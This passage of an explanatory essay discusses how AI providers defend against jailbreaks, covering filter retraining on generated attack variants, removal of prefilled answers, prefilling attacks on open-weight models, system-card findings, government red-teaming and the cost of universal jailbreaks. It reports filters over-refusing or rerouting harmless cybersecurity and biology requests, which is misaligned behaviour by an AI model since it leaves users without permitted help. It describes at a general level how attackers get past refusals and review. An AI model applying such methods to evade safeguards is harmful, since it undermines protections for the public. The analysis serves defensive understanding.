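The variants therefore still succeeded at about 1/16 of their original rate, compared with 1/250 for the familiar attacks. They included different ways of encoding a request and different stories around it. All were related to attacks the provider had seen, so the 93.6% doesn't measure protection against an entirely new strategy.

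To measure what the generated examples added, Peng and colleagues trained another filter on only the observed jailbreaks, repeated until the dataset was the same size. Attacks of both kinds together succeeded about 12% of the time against this filter, compared with 1.3% when the dataset contained 1,000 generated attempts per strategy. The variety of the generated examples thus stopped almost nine tenths of the attacks that succeeded when the observed jailbreaks were merely repeated. Peng and colleagues also set the filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate on harmless requests unchanged, so the improvement didn't come from blocking requests indiscriminately.

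Training a filter this way once gives average-case protection against the attacks it resembles. Repeating the process is closer to adversarial training, with real attackers searching for what defeats the current filter. The provider trains on the attacks it catches, and the next attackers face a different filter. Unlike adversarial training in a laboratory, this loop improves the filter only after a real attack has succeeded and the provider has noticed it. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who understand the update process might design strategies to exploit it.

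### Removing an attack route

Adversarial training tries to make a model safe against every change an attacker is allowed to make. Providers can also reduce the number of allowed changes by removing features. For example, if users can't write the start of the model's answer, no amount of searching will give attackers an opening they can use.

Anthropic ended support for prefilled answers starting with Claude 4.6. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary, and doesn't give security as the reason. One of the old uses it lists is getting around unneeded refusals, which shows how similar ordinary use and attack can be.

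The removal is only partial, because earlier models still accept prefilled answers and developers can place messages in the assistant's name elsewhere in a conversation. An attacker can also use the request to ask for a particular opening, though the model can then refuse.

Developers of open-weight models can't make the same change, because anyone with the weights can choose the software that runs them. For the same reason, they can't require an external filter, suspend a user or update copies already downloaded. Their protection has to be in the weights. Struppek and colleagues found that prefilling attacks succeeded on almost every request to most of the large models they surveyed.

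### System cards and government tests

Anthropic now builds its releases around these outer layers. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only approved users get direct access to the less restricted Mythos version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A model can therefore become slightly worse at refusing harmful requests while the company still considers the whole system safe to release.

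The drawback is again over-refusal. According to the same document, Fable 5.1's filters will block some harmless or borderline cybersecurity work, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. When Anthropic released the model's predecessor, Fable 5, it explained that requests flagged by the cybersecurity filters go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions were rerouted in the same way. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a biology filter on that model too, and tells developers how to send declined requests to another model automatically. Rerouting a harmless request disrupts the user's work less than refusing it outright, so the provider can set a stricter threshold.

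After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that getting past the model's refusals doesn't switch off the separate safeguards, SecurityWeek reported. The company also reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content. This is reassuring about attacks that Anthropic knows how to recognise, but an answer disguised well enough to pass the filters might also pass the review, so the review can't rule out successful attacks.

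Government testing offers a more independent view. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the AI Security Institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. However, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That increase may not last, because in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

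### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

Anthropic argues that its filters make even successful jailbreaks take far more effort to discover. The testers in its programmes could keep trying after the filters blocked them, but a real attacker might lose access. Suppose a provider closes an account after 100 blocked requests, and an attacker needs 198,000 attempts, almost all of which the filters block. The attacker would go through nearly 2,000 accounts, and each closure would give the provider another chance to investigate.

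Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful. Two of the attacks on the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively. An attacker who needs reliable instructions and can't judge their quality would lose much of the benefit, although Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that degrade the model less.

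Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why partial protection might matter. A project has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unrestricted model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the filters, the attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and partial detail on the rest, where the success rate is only 50%. The average success rate per step is then

$$0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.5=0.77$$

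The chance of completing all 50 steps falls by a factor of $(0.95/0.77)^{50}$, or about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold from simulations. The exact figure means little, because real attackers can retry failed steps, and success at one step affects the next. But this calculation shows why an attacker who needs many correct answers gains less from a jailbreak that works only sometimes.

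A universal jailbreak removes this advantage entirely, since it restores the unrestricted model's success rate at every step. It can also be shared. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that took 30 hours to find, the effort works out to less than two minutes per user. Many of them may lack the skill, patience or spare accounts to find it themselves.

Rapid updating is the natural response, and it should work best against jailbreaks that circulate widely, because the provider is likely to see them too. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it for a few requests gives the provider much less to detect. Peng and colleagues therefore argue that the value of rapid response depends on the harm. The provider has time to notice and fix the vulnerability if an attacker needs weeks of help, but an update the next day is too late if one answer is enough.
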